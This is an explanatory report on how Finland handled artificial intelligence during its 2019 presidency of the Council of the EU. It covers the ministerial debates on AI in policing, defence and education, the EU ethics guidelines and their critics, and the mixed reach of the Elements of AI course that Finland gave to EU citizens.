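# Finland's AI policy during its 2019 presidency of the Council of the EU

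## What had the EU already agreed on AI when Finland took the chair?

In the second half of 2019, Finland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Council is where ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws, in most fields together with the European Parliament, and its presidency passes to another member state every six months. During its presidency, Finland put artificial intelligence (AI) before ministers for home affairs, education and telecommunications, and hosted a discussion of it among defence ministers. It also published principles for the use of data and paid to translate Elements of AI, a free online course, into every official EU language.

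In April 2019 a group of experts working for the European Commission, the EU's executive, published ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission did not propose an AI law until April 2021, so during Finland's six-month presidency the EU had a plan and voluntary guidelines but no bill.

### What a presidency can and cannot do

The country holding the Council presidency sets much of the agenda, writes the papers, and looks for wording that enough governments can accept. It also chairs most meetings of ministers and of the officials who prepare them, though the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs chairs the formal meetings of foreign and defence ministers. The presidency does not propose laws, because with few exceptions only the Commission can. The Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse.

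A presidency probably has most influence when a bill is under negotiation, because it drafts the Council's compromises and bargains with Parliament on behalf of the governments. There was no AI bill to negotiate in 2019, so Finland had to use softer tools. Ministers can agree Council conclusions, which state a political position but are not law. They can also hold a policy debate, which is guided by questions from the presidency and adopts no text. The presidency sets out the questions and background in a discussion paper, so it has considerable influence over what ministers discuss but very little over their answers. Ministers can also meet informally, usually in the presidency country, but cannot take formal decisions there.

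Romania, which held the chair just before Finland, had used two of these tools on AI on a single day. The Council of the European Union's *Neuvoston päätelmät koordinoidusta tekoälysuunnitelmasta* (2019), the Finnish version of a cover note to ministers, records the steps. Romania drafted conclusions, which a working party of national officials discussed at four meetings in January 2019. Romania then made several changes to balance member states' interests. The governments' permanent representatives in Brussels confirmed the text on 6 February, and ministers adopted it on 18 February. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence on Competitiveness Council agenda for 18 February* reported that Romania planned to ask ministers, before the adoption, where they saw weaknesses in the EU's existing AI plan. Negotiating conclusions and leading ministers' discussions were roughly what a presidency could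 do on AI that year.

Finland's EU presidency is easily confused with its chairmanship of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which ended in May 2019. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU and with many more members. As chair, Finland co-organised a two-day conference in Helsinki, ending on 27 February 2019, on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The conclusions, listed on the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* page, included democratic oversight of how AI is designed and used, effective ways to prevent discrimination, and transparency of algorithms. Ó Fathaigh (2019) notes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the Council of Europe's foreign ministers agreed on 17 May to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.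 EU ministers had not gone that far. None of this bound the EU, and it is not part of Finland's record in the EU chair.

### The Coordinated Plan and the February conclusions

AI became a separate EU policy field under Jean-Claude Juncker's European Commission (2014–2019). In their working paper *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Niklas and Dencik counted more than 240 EU policy documents mentioning AI in 2018 and almost 170 in 2019. The most important of these for the member states was the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission presented on 7 December 2018 after preparing it with the member states, Norway and Switzerland.

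The Coordinated Plan was mostly about money and capacity. The Commission thought European investment in AI was low and fragmented compared with that of the United States and China. It wanted public and private spending to total at least €20 billion over 2018–2020 and then rise to €20 billion a year during the following decade. The Commission itself would contribute €1.5 billion from the research budget for 2018–2020, and it proposed at least €1 billion a year after that. The rest would have to come from governments and companies, which the plan could not compel to invest.

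Besides investment, the European Commission (2018) listed data, talent and trust as the other areas of joint work. Trust covered the ethics guidelines, still in draft, and a review of existing law "where needed". Member states and the Commission were to review the plan every year. All member states were encouraged to have a national AI strategy, or to include AI in a broader strategy, by mid-2019. The Commission counted five countries that already had one: France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany.

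*Komission tiedonanto* (Sipinen, 2019), a memorandum from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment dated 30 January, set out the Finnish government's favourable view of the plan. Finland supported the yearly updates and wanted concrete targets for what the measures should achieve, with as little administrative burden as possible. It also wanted law flexible enough for innovation but with strong protection for consumers and personal data, and it thought people should be better able to understand decisions made by AI. Its most distinctive view was that AI could not be used on a large scale without a working data economy, in which data can move. The same idea appears in the programme for the presidency five months later.

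The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019), which ministers adopted under Romania's chairmanship, has fifteen points, most of them on investment, small businesses, data and skills. Two come closer to regulation. In point 11, ministers took note of the coming ethics guidelines and stressed that applying them would help to protect citizens' rights, while "making ethics in Artificial Intelligence a competitive advantage for European industry". In point 12, they called for a review, where appropriate, of existing laws on matters such as safety, privacy, liability and decisions made without human involvement, but did not ask for a separate AI law. The Commission was to ensure that any legislation, old or new, encouraged the development of AI across borders.

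In point 15, ministers also reserved for the Council a "key role" in monitoring the Coordinated Plan and its yearly updates, which gave any later presidency a reason to put AI on the agenda. Agence Europe's *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* reported straight after the meeting that some countries, including Ireland, looked likely to miss the mid-2019 date for national strategies. That date had arrived by the time Finland took over.

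### The Ethics Guidelines and their critics

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group) wrote the guidelines. The Commission chose its 52 members from nearly 500 applicants in June 2018. The group published a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define Trustworthy AI, their central term, as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. It must be robust both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

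From four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises:

- Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions, and humans should oversee the system.
- Technical robustness and safety. The system should withstand attacks, have a fallback plan, and give accurate and reproducible results.
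- Privacy and data governance, which includes the quality of the data and legitimate access to it.
- Transparency. It should be possible to trace and explain decisions, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being, with future generations and other living beings in view.
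- Accountability, through audits and through redress for people whom a system has harmed.

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, backed the seven requirements but said that the Guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal duties. It also called for organisations to apply them in proportion to the risk. For example, a program that suggests the wrong book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, and could be supervised less closely.

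The group turned each requirement into questions that a developer or user of AI could work through. This assessment list was the part of the Guidelines still unfinished during Finland's presidency. The Commission opened a public trial of it on 26 June 2019, five days before Finland took the chair, and closed it on 1 December. Organisations tried out the list and gave feedback through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The Expert Group published the final version in July 2020. For most of Finland's presidency, therefore, the EU's main text on AI ethics was still being tested, and the Commission had said it would decide on next steps only after the trial.

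The sharpest criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's 52 members. He called the result "ethical white-washing" in an op-ed for *Der Tagesspiegel*, published in English as *Ethics washing made in Europe*. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the charge is that companies join debates about ethics to delay or prevent laws, and that the longer the debate goes on, the longer their business models stay safe. The final Guidelines set no "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should be allowed to pursue. They mention lethal autonomous weapons and the tracking of individuals only as examples of "critical concerns". In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, expressed the same disappointment.

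According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger told a conference that the Guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now".

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), said they were no substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. The group left regulation to a second document, its policy and investment recommendations, published on 26 June 2019. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, made a similar case in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the assessment list was meant to keep voluntary guidelines from becoming an "empty PR-exercise" and that the Guidelines were for people who build and use AI, while the recommendations were for governments and EU institutions.

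This is a good answer to the claim that the group meant to block legislation, but a weaker one to the complaint about delay, because the trial and revision of the list took until July 2020 and the first bill came nine months after that. Still, the European Commission later wrote that the seven requirements were guiding its legislative work, so the Guidelines do not seem to have replaced law. It is hard to know whether a law would have come sooner without them.

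### Finland's starting point

When Finland took the chair, it had more AI policy of its own than most member states. Mika Lintilä, then minister of economic affairs, launched a national AI programme in May 2017 to make Finland a leader in applying AI, a focus chosen as sensible for a small country. The programme began with eight "key actions" and later added three, on the future of work, ethics and security. More than 100 experts worked in its sub-groups. Finland also hosted a European ministerial conference on AI in October 2018. Its free online course, launched the same year, was attracting attention abroad by 2019.

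The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published the programme's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence*, in English on 12 June 2019, less than three weeks before the presidency began. Its recommendations for the next twelve months included making the digital economy, "founded on artificial intelligence, data and platform economy", a key theme of the presidency.

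Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who signed the report's preface as chair of Finland's national AI programme, also headed the Expert Group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. *Europe steps up focus on regulating AI*, a trade-press article on the group's launch, introduced him by his business posts, including the chairmanships of the packaging company Huhtamaki and the media company Sanoma.

Ala-Pietilä's two posts gave Finland good contacts and a close view of the work on the Guidelines, but Finland did not write them and had no vote on the text. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) describes the Expert Group's members as representatives of academia, business and civil society. They did not sit on behalf of their governments, whose representatives met the group separately. The Finnish ministry still claimed some of the credit,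 listing the leadership of the Expert Group in its final report among the ways Finland had become visible in Europe.

Given all this, *Finland's Presidency Programme* (2019) has surprisingly little about AI. AI comes up in three paragraphs of its sixteen pages, and its main priorities are the rule of law, a competitive and socially inclusive EU, climate action and security. In the chapter on the single market, Finland listed "digitalisation, artificial intelligence and the data and platform economy" as key drivers of productivity, growth and employment. This is close to the wording of the ministry's recommendation, but the ministry's report already describes the presidency's priorities, so either may have influenced the other. The next paragraph repeats the substance of the January memorandum, that the data economy is the basis for new technologies such as AI and the EU should therefore make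 data more available and easier to combine and use, while respecting people's rights and privacy.

The third passage is in the defence chapter, where Finland promised to promote discussion of AI and digitalisation "with a view to developing the capabilities of tomorrow". Even there the argument is partly economic, because the next sentence is about AI's enormous commercial potential and the need for Europeans to be frontrunners.

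Finnish researchers read the programme in much the same way. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) welcomed it on 3 July. Its director, Samuel Kaski, talked about competition with China and the United States and the danger of a brain drain. He hoped Finland would not neglect its own AI programme while running the EU's meetings.

The programme names neither the Ethics Guidelines nor the Coordinated Plan. Its general commitments to human rights and privacy could partly overlap with them, but Finland did not promise ministers a discussion of Trustworthy AI or mention the trial of the assessment list, which had opened a few days before its term began.

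## What did ministers discuss about trustworthy AI under Finland's presidency?

Finland had promised to promote discussion of AI only in the defence chapter of its programme. It also raised the subject with home affairs ministers in July and education ministers in November, and telecommunications ministers debated it on 3 December. The three earlier discussions were each about what AI could do in one field, with ethics as one concern among several. None was about the Ethics Guidelines as such.

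### Home affairs ministers and AI for the police

Home affairs ministers met informally in Helsinki on 18 July, with Finland's interior minister, Maria Ohisalo, in the chair. *Informal Justice & Home Affairs meeting, Finnish Council Presidency*, a notice from the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists AI as the subject of the working lunch. The working sessions were to cover internal security and migration, and the afternoon was set aside for an exercise on hybrid threats, in which an attacker combines methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

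Finland wrote a four-page discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2019), for the lunch. It opens with the Expert Group's definition of AI as systems designed by humans that are given a complex goal, collect and interpret data about their environment, and decide on the best action to reach the goal. This covers programs that follow symbolic rules as well as those that learn from data. Finland took little else directly from the Expert Group. The paper uses the phrase "trustworthy AI" once and does not mention the Ethics Guidelines, published three months earlier.

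Finland's starting point was that police have more data than they can handle. It saw several uses for AI:

- Intelligent search. Software could look through video for a person who fits a description or an old photograph, or who is carrying the insignia of an extremist group. It could also find cases similar to the one an investigator is working on.
- A digital assistant. Officers would talk or write to it in ordinary language and use it to work with several programs at once. Finland thought a spoken version would help patrols who were busy with people at an incident.
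- Anomaly detection. A system could flag unusual events on surveillance cameras, in computer networks, or in financial data, where they might be signs of fraud or money laundering. Analysis of social media could show links between people, places, vehicles and events.

The paper covers the risks at greater length than the uses. Finland worried that deepfakes (doctored images or videos of a person) would erode trust in the media and allow people to dispute most digital evidence. It wanted priority given to developing tools that detect fake media, but warned that tools for detecting influence operations are difficult to build and could interfere with free speech. As one alternative, it suggested an independently supervised public service that would compare news items with a database of known fakes.

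Another worry was biased training data. If the faces used to train a recognition system are not representative, the system may identify the wrong people, and some groups may suffer more than others. Finland concluded that developers need lawful access to large, representative datasets, which it admitted was a major challenge in the security field.

That is hard to reconcile with what Finland wrote about privacy. It called mass surveillance "already a reality in some parts of the world" and warned that systems might extract medical and psychological details from surveillance data. Yet the first use on its own list was software that searches video for a particular person. Finland did not explain how to distinguish useful search from mass surveillance, which is probably the biggest gap in the paper.

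As remedies, Finland proposed requiring a digital assistant to explain its reasoning and undergo an "ethical audit", and giving police clear guidelines on using AI, including its role in sensitive decisions. It also discussed miniature drones that could use facial recognition to carry out assassinations. To address this threat, it suggested minimum security standards for products with both civilian and military uses, and compulsory registration for certain robots and AI products. It wrote that a ban on lethal autonomous systems "could be considered".

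These were only suggestions, and Finland did not say who would carry out the ethical audit, what standard they would use, or what would happen to a system that failed. Its main reason for wanting an audit was fairly practical, since bias and a lack of transparency could make the public distrustful, which would keep police from making full use of AI. The February conclusions had similarly treated ethics as a competitive advantage for European industry.

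Finland asked ministers four questions:

1. What role do they see for AI in law enforcement?
2. Is AI more of a danger or a benefit, and what will matter most in how it develops?
3. Should member states deal with it individually, or should EU bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency, be closely involved?
4. How can the EU get the most out of the technology, knowledge and training data that individual bodies and countries hold, so that it stays competitive?

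None of these asks directly about the audit, the guidelines or the ban.

Very little is public about how ministers answered. Avramopoulos (2019), the commissioner for home affairs, spent two sentences on the lunch in *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the press conference*. He called it "an interesting discussion" about harnessing AI for law enforcement and welcomed AI as a key priority of the presidency. The Nomad Today's *EU Interior ministers discuss the future of internal security and migration policy*, which draws on the Finnish government's press release, covers the other sessions but does not mention AI. It is therefore unclear whether any minister supported an audit or a ban.

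Statewatch's *EU plans for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019) was one of the few public reactions. It mostly quoted Finland's paper, under a headline about getting ready to meet your "friendly 'digital assistant'".

### What was left of AI by October and December

Home affairs ministers returned to the subject in Luxembourg on 8 October, when they discussed AI alongside other new technologies such as 5G networks, encryption, drones and 3D printing. Finland's paper for the debate, *The future direction of EU internal security* (Council of the EU, 2019), was mostly about a proposed innovation lab at Europol. The lab would follow new technology, talk to industry and universities, and develop tools that national police forces could share.

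This time Finland mostly asked ministers whether they agreed that the EU needed a coordinated approach, that the lab should drive innovation as well as monitor it, that it should bring police together with academia and existing public bodies, and that developers of technologies such as 5G should systematically take police needs into account.

Finland called for a balance between police powers and fundamental rights, but it also thought the limitations of the current legal framework were "obvious" and gave profiling as one example. It no longer mentioned the July ideas of an ethical audit and police guidelines.

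Ministers broadly supported the lab, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for 7 and 8 October. They wanted it to avoid duplicating existing bodies and to work more closely with the private sector, and some asked for proper funding for Europol. The Council's web summary, *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 October 2019* (2019), adds that ministers wanted the authorities to be proactive while protecting privacy and fundamental rights. Neither account is more specific about AI.

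The lab was the most concrete result of these talks, but it was not only about AI, and the idea does not seem to have been Finland's. The EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, an official who advises the Council, wrote in the Council of the EU's *Embracing new and disruptive technologies in internal security and justice* (2020) that ministers had endorsed the coordinator's own proposal in October 2019. Finland put the proposal on the agenda and got ministers to back it.

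AI received even less attention in December. Finland summed up six months of talks in the Council of the EU's *Future direction of EU Internal Security* (2019), a report dated 22 November. The report mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that can help the authorities but also criminals. An annex lists the papers behind the report, including Finland's July paper on the future of internal security but not the one on AI and law enforcement.

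Finland wanted laws on new technologies to take better account of police and security interests, a point in the report that matters for later AI policy. *JHA Ministers Conclude Debate on Future of EU Internal Security* (Wahl, 2020) identifies this as one of the report's main messages on technology. In July, Finland had mostly asked how to make police AI acceptable to the public, but by December it was more concerned that the law might hold the police back. Ministers discussed the report over lunch at their meeting of 2 and 3 December and adopted no text on it.

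Justice and home affairs ministers returned to AI and internal security in June 2021, when they had the proposed AI Act to discuss. Statewatch's *EU* (2021) published the presidency's paper on what the Act would mean for the security services.

### Defence ministers and human control over weapons

The defence discussion took place over an informal dinner in Helsinki on 28 August, the evening before the ministers' main working sessions. Federica Mogherini, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, chaired the meeting, and defence minister Antti Kaikkonen represented Finland, the host.

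Before the defence ministers met, Finland set out its aims in *EU defence ministers to discuss the future of defence cooperation in Helsinki* (Finnish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2019). It wanted to stimulate discussion of AI and encourage the use of AI in developing EU defence. Ministers were to discuss how to do that, how the EU could keep up with technology elsewhere, and the ethical and legal questions. Finland did not repeat the suggestion of a ban on lethal autonomous systems that it had made to home affairs ministers six weeks earlier.

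The guests were members of the Global Tech Panel, a group of technology executives, investors and other experts that Mogherini had brought together the year before. Representatives of NATO and the United Nations also came. Before the dinner, the panel held its own meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Risto Siilasmaa, the chairman of Nokia and a member of the panel, hosted the meeting. It was the panel's third on the subject, after ones in Seattle and Espoo. The ministers had already discussed AI informally in Bucharest in January, under Romania's presidency.

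*EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives some idea of what the panel told ministers. The panel said AI was cheap, easy to obtain and developing very fast, but still at an early stage, at "1-2 % of human cognitive abilities". That figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. More broadly, the panel said AI offered great opportunities but had to respect ethical principles and, in the EU's view, stay under human control.

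The two official accounts differ slightly on how far ministers went on autonomous weapons. The EEAS article quotes Mogherini as saying that the discussion included "the need to have standards and regulations" to keep these weapons within international law and under human control at every stage. In the transcript, *Remarks by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the press conference* (Mogherini, 2019), she said more carefully that they had discussed "whether and how" there was such a need. The transcript is probably the better guide, and it suggests that ministers considered the case for rules without agreeing that rules were necessary.

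Mogherini also said that the EU and its member states should help build a global consensus on these weapons, which was proving particularly difficult at the UN. She announced no next step on AI, and the draft agenda for the formal defence meeting of 12 November had no separate item on it. She had much more to report on maritime security, which ministers discussed the next morning. They had decided to finish the technical work on a scheme for coordinating national navies and had named the Gulf of Guinea as a first test.

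Finland continued the discussion at a lower level with a conference in Brussels on 14 November, held with the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign policy think tank. About 90 people attended, according to the EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the speakers included representatives of NATO, the European Defence Agency and the Finnish, German and Latvian governments. They discussed how AI might change the way the EU and NATO think about defence, and where the two could cooperate more closely. Officials, industry and researchers exchanged views but made no commitments.

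### Education ministers and the Ethics Guidelines

Of the three debates, the one on education was the most closely related to the Ethics Guidelines. It was also the only one held at a formal Council meeting with AI as a separate agenda item. Li Andersson, Finland's education minister, chaired the public debate in Brussels on 8 November.

In its discussion paper *Artificial intelligence in education and training* (Council of the EU, 2019), Finland said that people need education to live and work with AI, and that schools can use AI to teach. On the first point, it cited an EU index that put the share of the EU's population with insufficient digital skills at 43% in 2017. It argued that everyone needed some understanding of AI, not only the specialists employers were looking for.

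Finland was hopeful that AI in education could adapt teaching to each learner, help reduce gaps in achievement and take over routine work from teachers. These uses need good data about learners, which Finland linked to its favourite theme, the data economy. It said people should be able to see their personal data and manage its reuse, which it thought would make them more willing to let it be shared.

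Finland called the Ethics Guidelines "the first step" towards AI that is morally responsible and legally and ethically defensible. It wrote that individual sectors may struggle to turn general guidelines into actions that affect daily decisions, so people in each sector have to discuss the principles in depth and put them in context. For example, being told that AI should be fair gives only limited help to a school that wants to use software to sort pupils. The school also has to know which differences between pupils the software may take into account and who can overrule it.

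This was a reasonable point, and timely because the public trial of the Guidelines' assessment list still had three weeks to run. But Finland asked ministers two much broader questions, without mentioning the trial or proposing guidelines for schools. The first was which policies could steer the design and use of AI so that it benefits society and Europe can compete. The second was what the EU and its members could do to advance AI in education over the next ten years.

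Ministers agreed that AI would soon have a huge impact on education. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for 8 November lists four possible steps that they identified:

- integrating AI into education and training;
- introducing coding in the early school years;
- introducing interdisciplinary studies, so that people fully understand how AI works and how it interacts with them;
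- helping people to develop critical thinking and problem solving, so that they do not rely entirely on AI.

Ministers also raised ethics and data protection, and warned that wider use of AI had to come with measures to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. The warning is worded much like a sentence in Finland's paper, so it is unclear how much of it came from ministers. The four steps are mainly about what people should learn, and do not cover how to turn general principles into rules that a school could apply, a point Finland had raised.

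Finland took that point further in December at a Helsinki workshop on AI in education. A speaker from Jisc (2019), the British agency for digital technology in universities and colleges, described being asked to look for "building blocks for the ethical use of AI in education". That task was closer to the practical question than anything ministers had discussed, but the workshop was not a meeting of governments.

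Education ministers debated AI again in May 2024, under Belgium's presidency, as Agence Europe's *Between ethical constraints and risk of digital divides* reported, but they did not adopt conclusions on it until 11 May 2026, under Cyprus's. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the text sent to ministers for approval, has 66 points and is much more specific than anything from 2019. Under the draft, AI tools must support teachers and not replace them, and teachers should help to choose and evaluate the tools. Governments should include AI literacy in teacher training where they can. The worry about relying too much on AI remains, with generative AI now the main example.

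In the 2026 conclusions, the Council also asks the Commission to promote its guidelines for educators on the ethical use of AI and data. This is the kind of sector-specific guidance that Finland's argument had pointed towards, though the conclusions do not credit Finland or the 2019 debate. The Council's press release, *AI in education* (2026), describes 2026 as the first time that education policy had dealt with the relationship between AI and teaching. Taken literally, this is wrong, since Finland had asked ministers about AI in education in 2019 and had written about the role of teachers. It may mean that these were the first conclusions on the subject.

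### The justice debate that did not take place

Finland had also considered a fourth discussion. Early in 2019 Antti Häkkänen, then justice minister, said in the Finnish Government's *Minister of Justice Häkkänen* (2019) that Finland would like to encourage discussion of AI's possibilities and challenges during its presidency, and stressed the rule of law. The Council of the EU's *Draft agendas for Council meetings, during the second semester of 2019* (2019), dated 27 June, lists "Artificial intelligence: judicial aspects" as an exchange of views at the justice ministers' meeting in December. The entry is marked "poss.", so Finland had not committed to holding the discussion.

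The ministers' exchange on AI almost certainly never took place. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) for 2 and 3 December covers the justice items individually, from victims' rights to environmental crime, and AI is not among them. The document mentions AI only in an announcement by Croatia, which was about to take over the presidency, that it would promote the use of AI in the justice sector. It is not clear why Finland dropped the item.

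On 7 October, justice ministers had mentioned AI's impact on fundamental rights during a wider exchange with the director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, digital heritage and place of children in justice system*, their July 2021 agenda included a separate discussion of AI in the courts. By then, Slovenia held the presidency and the Commission had proposed its AI law.

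None of the Council conclusions adopted at these meetings was devoted to AI. The AI talks left discussion papers, short records of what ministers had said, and general support for a Europol lab that would deal with AI among other things. Ministers did adopt conclusions on other matters. Justice and home affairs ministers adopted them on subjects including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, child sexual abuse, victims' rights and alternatives to prison, and education ministers adopted conclusions on lifelong learning on the same day as their AI debate.

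## What was the Elements of AI gift, and did it reach one per cent of EU citizens?

In December 2019, at the end of its presidency, Finland offered the Elements of AI course to everyone in the EU, aiming to teach one per cent of EU citizens the basics of AI. The course reached far fewer people than that, and as of 2026 it still has not met the target.

### What the course teaches

The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, launched Elements of AI in spring 2018. Reaktor's education business, now called MinnaLearn, runs it with the university. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*, a page on an EU skills platform, lists six chapters in the introductory course: what AI is, solving problems with AI, real applications, machine learning, neural networks, and the impact of AI. Learners need no programming and only simple mathematics. They learn, for example,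 how a program can play chess or recognise spam, and they read about risks such as biased or manipulative systems. A second course, Building AI, covers the algorithms and is easier for people who know some Python, a programming language.

The course has no videos because, as Heintz and Roos (2021) explain in *Elements of AI*, video is hard to skim or go back over at one's own pace. Fredrik Heintz teaches the course at Linköping University in Sweden, and Teemu Roos teaches it in Helsinki, where he led its development. Estimates of how long the course takes range from 30 to 60 hours.

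In 2021 the course had 25 questions. Software marked the multiple-choice ones. At least three other learners graded each written answer from 1 to 5, and a teacher then decided whether it passed. To get a certificate, a learner had to answer every question and get at least half right. Learners now need to complete only 90% of the exercises, which is slightly easier. A certificate therefore shows that someone has worked through the material and understood a fair amount of it, but it is not a demanding qualification.

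The course's first goal was to have one per cent of Finns, about 55,000 people, study the basics of AI, and it met that goal within months. By the time of the gift, more than 220,000 students from over 110 countries had taken the course, according to Digital Watch's *Finland offers AI course for free to EU citizens*. Finland probably chose the same percentage for the EU because the course had met its first goal so quickly.

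### The gift and its price

Finland announced the gift in Brussels on 10 December 2019, alongside a meeting of EU employment ministers. Presidencies usually give out things like ties and scarves. Timo Harakka, then employment minister, said on the Elements of AI website that he and state secretary Pilvi Torsti had wanted an "intangible gift" instead.

According to The Nomad Today's *Finland to offer EU citizens free online training*, Harakka said the investment was meant to equip people with digital skills, improve practical understanding of AI, and strengthen Europe's digital leadership. He argued that the EU had to invest in people, whatever their age or education, because work was changing and global competition was getting tougher. Finland had made a similar case to education ministers a month earlier.

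The course was to be free to Europeans during 2020 and 2021 and available in all official EU languages. The Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment set aside €1,679,000 for it. The European Commission provided the translations, so this was not the full cost. Most of Finland's money went to Reaktor for setting up and launching the new language versions. Reaktor charged €82,000 for each of the first six and €58,000 for each one after that, plus €13,400 a month for coordination and a small support fee. The launch fees for twenty versions came to about €1.3 million.

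The ministry estimated that up to five million people would take the course, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland launches free AI skills course for EU citizens*. That is roughly one per cent of the EU's population including the United Kingdom, and works out at about €0.34 of Finnish money per intended learner. The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, before any of the new versions came out, so one per cent fell to about 4.5 million people and the cost rose to about €0.37 each.

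It was never very clear what counted as "training" someone. Reaktor measured progress by dividing the number of people who had registered by the population, so someone who signed up but never answered a question counted towards the target.

### The roll-out

Reaktor planned to launch six to eight versions a quarter and finish by the end of 2020. Then the pandemic started, and many universities had more urgent things to do. Latvia launched first, on 6 May 2020, and no other country followed until September. Lithuania, France, Belgium, Malta, Ireland, Poland, Croatia, Romania and Italy launched between September and December. Eleven more countries followed between February and April 2021, ending with Slovenia and Spain.

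Each country had an academic partner to support learners, such as the Sorbonne in France, University College Cork in Ireland and the Jagiellonian University in Poland. Finnish embassies helped find partners and publicise the course. In Denmark, the embassy used its contacts to get Crown Prince Frederik to attend the launch.

Hungary was the main failure. Reaktor's *Elements of AI* (2020), a progress report to the ministry dated 12 November, says that the Hungarian partner, which worked under the Hungarian government's direction, withdrew that summer. The government had wanted the course's user data without sharing it with Reaktor or the University of Helsinki, but the project's contract did not allow that. Hungary still had no launch date in May 2021. The Finnish government later said that the course was available in all official EU languages, as it had promised.

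Translation did not always make much difference. The table gives early figures from Reaktor's 6 May progress report, *Elements of AI* (2021), for five countries that launched the course that spring.

| Country | Launch in 2021 | University partner | Learners in the national version | Learners in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 19 March | Delft University of Technology | 717 | almost 5,000 |
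| Portugal | 23 March | Nova | 1,708 | almost 2,000 |
| Greece | 29 March | National Technical University of Athens | 523 | about 1,500 |
| Austria | 30 March | University of Graz | 89 | about 1,300 |
| Denmark | 6 April | University of Copenhagen | 443 | almost 1,900 |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the new versions, which were only weeks old, while the English course had been open since 2018. But new learners in Romania also preferred English. In the first week after the Romanian version launched, about 2,500 people signed up for the English course and about 170 for the Romanian one. The Romanian partner had expected the translation to matter most for people outside the technology industry, who were harder to reach.

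Croatia was the main exception. More than 2,000 people signed up for the Croatian version within a day and 10,000 within a week. The country's largest bank and a big telecoms company backed the local partners, and about 30 firms soon agreed to take part. Reaktor's *Elements of AI* (2020), the report of 16 December, quotes an organiser from the association CroAI who attributed the success partly to luck, because Croatian technology companies were doing well when most other news was bad, and the campaign used their stories. Publicity and timing seem to have mattered at least as much as language.

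### How far short it fell

By the spring of 2021, when nearly all the new versions were out, Reaktor counted 251,573 registered users in the EU. That was 0.056% of the population, or about one-eighteenth of the target.

Even this figure makes the gift look more successful than it was, because it includes users in three countries that had the course before Finland's initiative. About 104,000 users were in Finland, 42,800 in Sweden and 39,500 in Germany. The Finnish number is partly an estimate, because the site did not record users' locations until 2019. The rest of the EU had only about 65,000 users. If Finland spent its whole budget, that comes to around €26 for each of them, which is still cheap for a course of 30 hours or more, but far more than €0.34.

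Far fewer people finished the course than enrolled. University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* put the completion rate at 15.9% of the 244,902 people then enrolled in the EU. ActuIA, a French technology magazine, calculated from this that about 39,000 had finished. The true figure is probably higher. Reaktor's completion rate for Finland, 30.5%, would mean nearly 32,000 people finished there, and more than 6,000 had finished in Sweden. That would leave almost nobody in the other 25 EU countries, so the 15.9% may be a simple average of national rates, which gives Luxembourg as much weight as Germany.

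Heintz and Roos reported that about 80,000 people worldwide had finished the course by May 2021. Even if all of them had lived in the EU, they would have made up less than 0.02% of its population.

Official statements sometimes confuse signing up for the course with finishing it. The university's rector, Sari Lindblom, said in its announcement that about 2% of Finns had completed the course, but 2% is roughly the share who had registered. Reaktor's figures suggest that about 0.6% had finished. The website thisisFINLAND's *State of the artificial* says that more than a million people have completed the course, while the University of Luxembourg's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* (2023) says that they had signed up for it.

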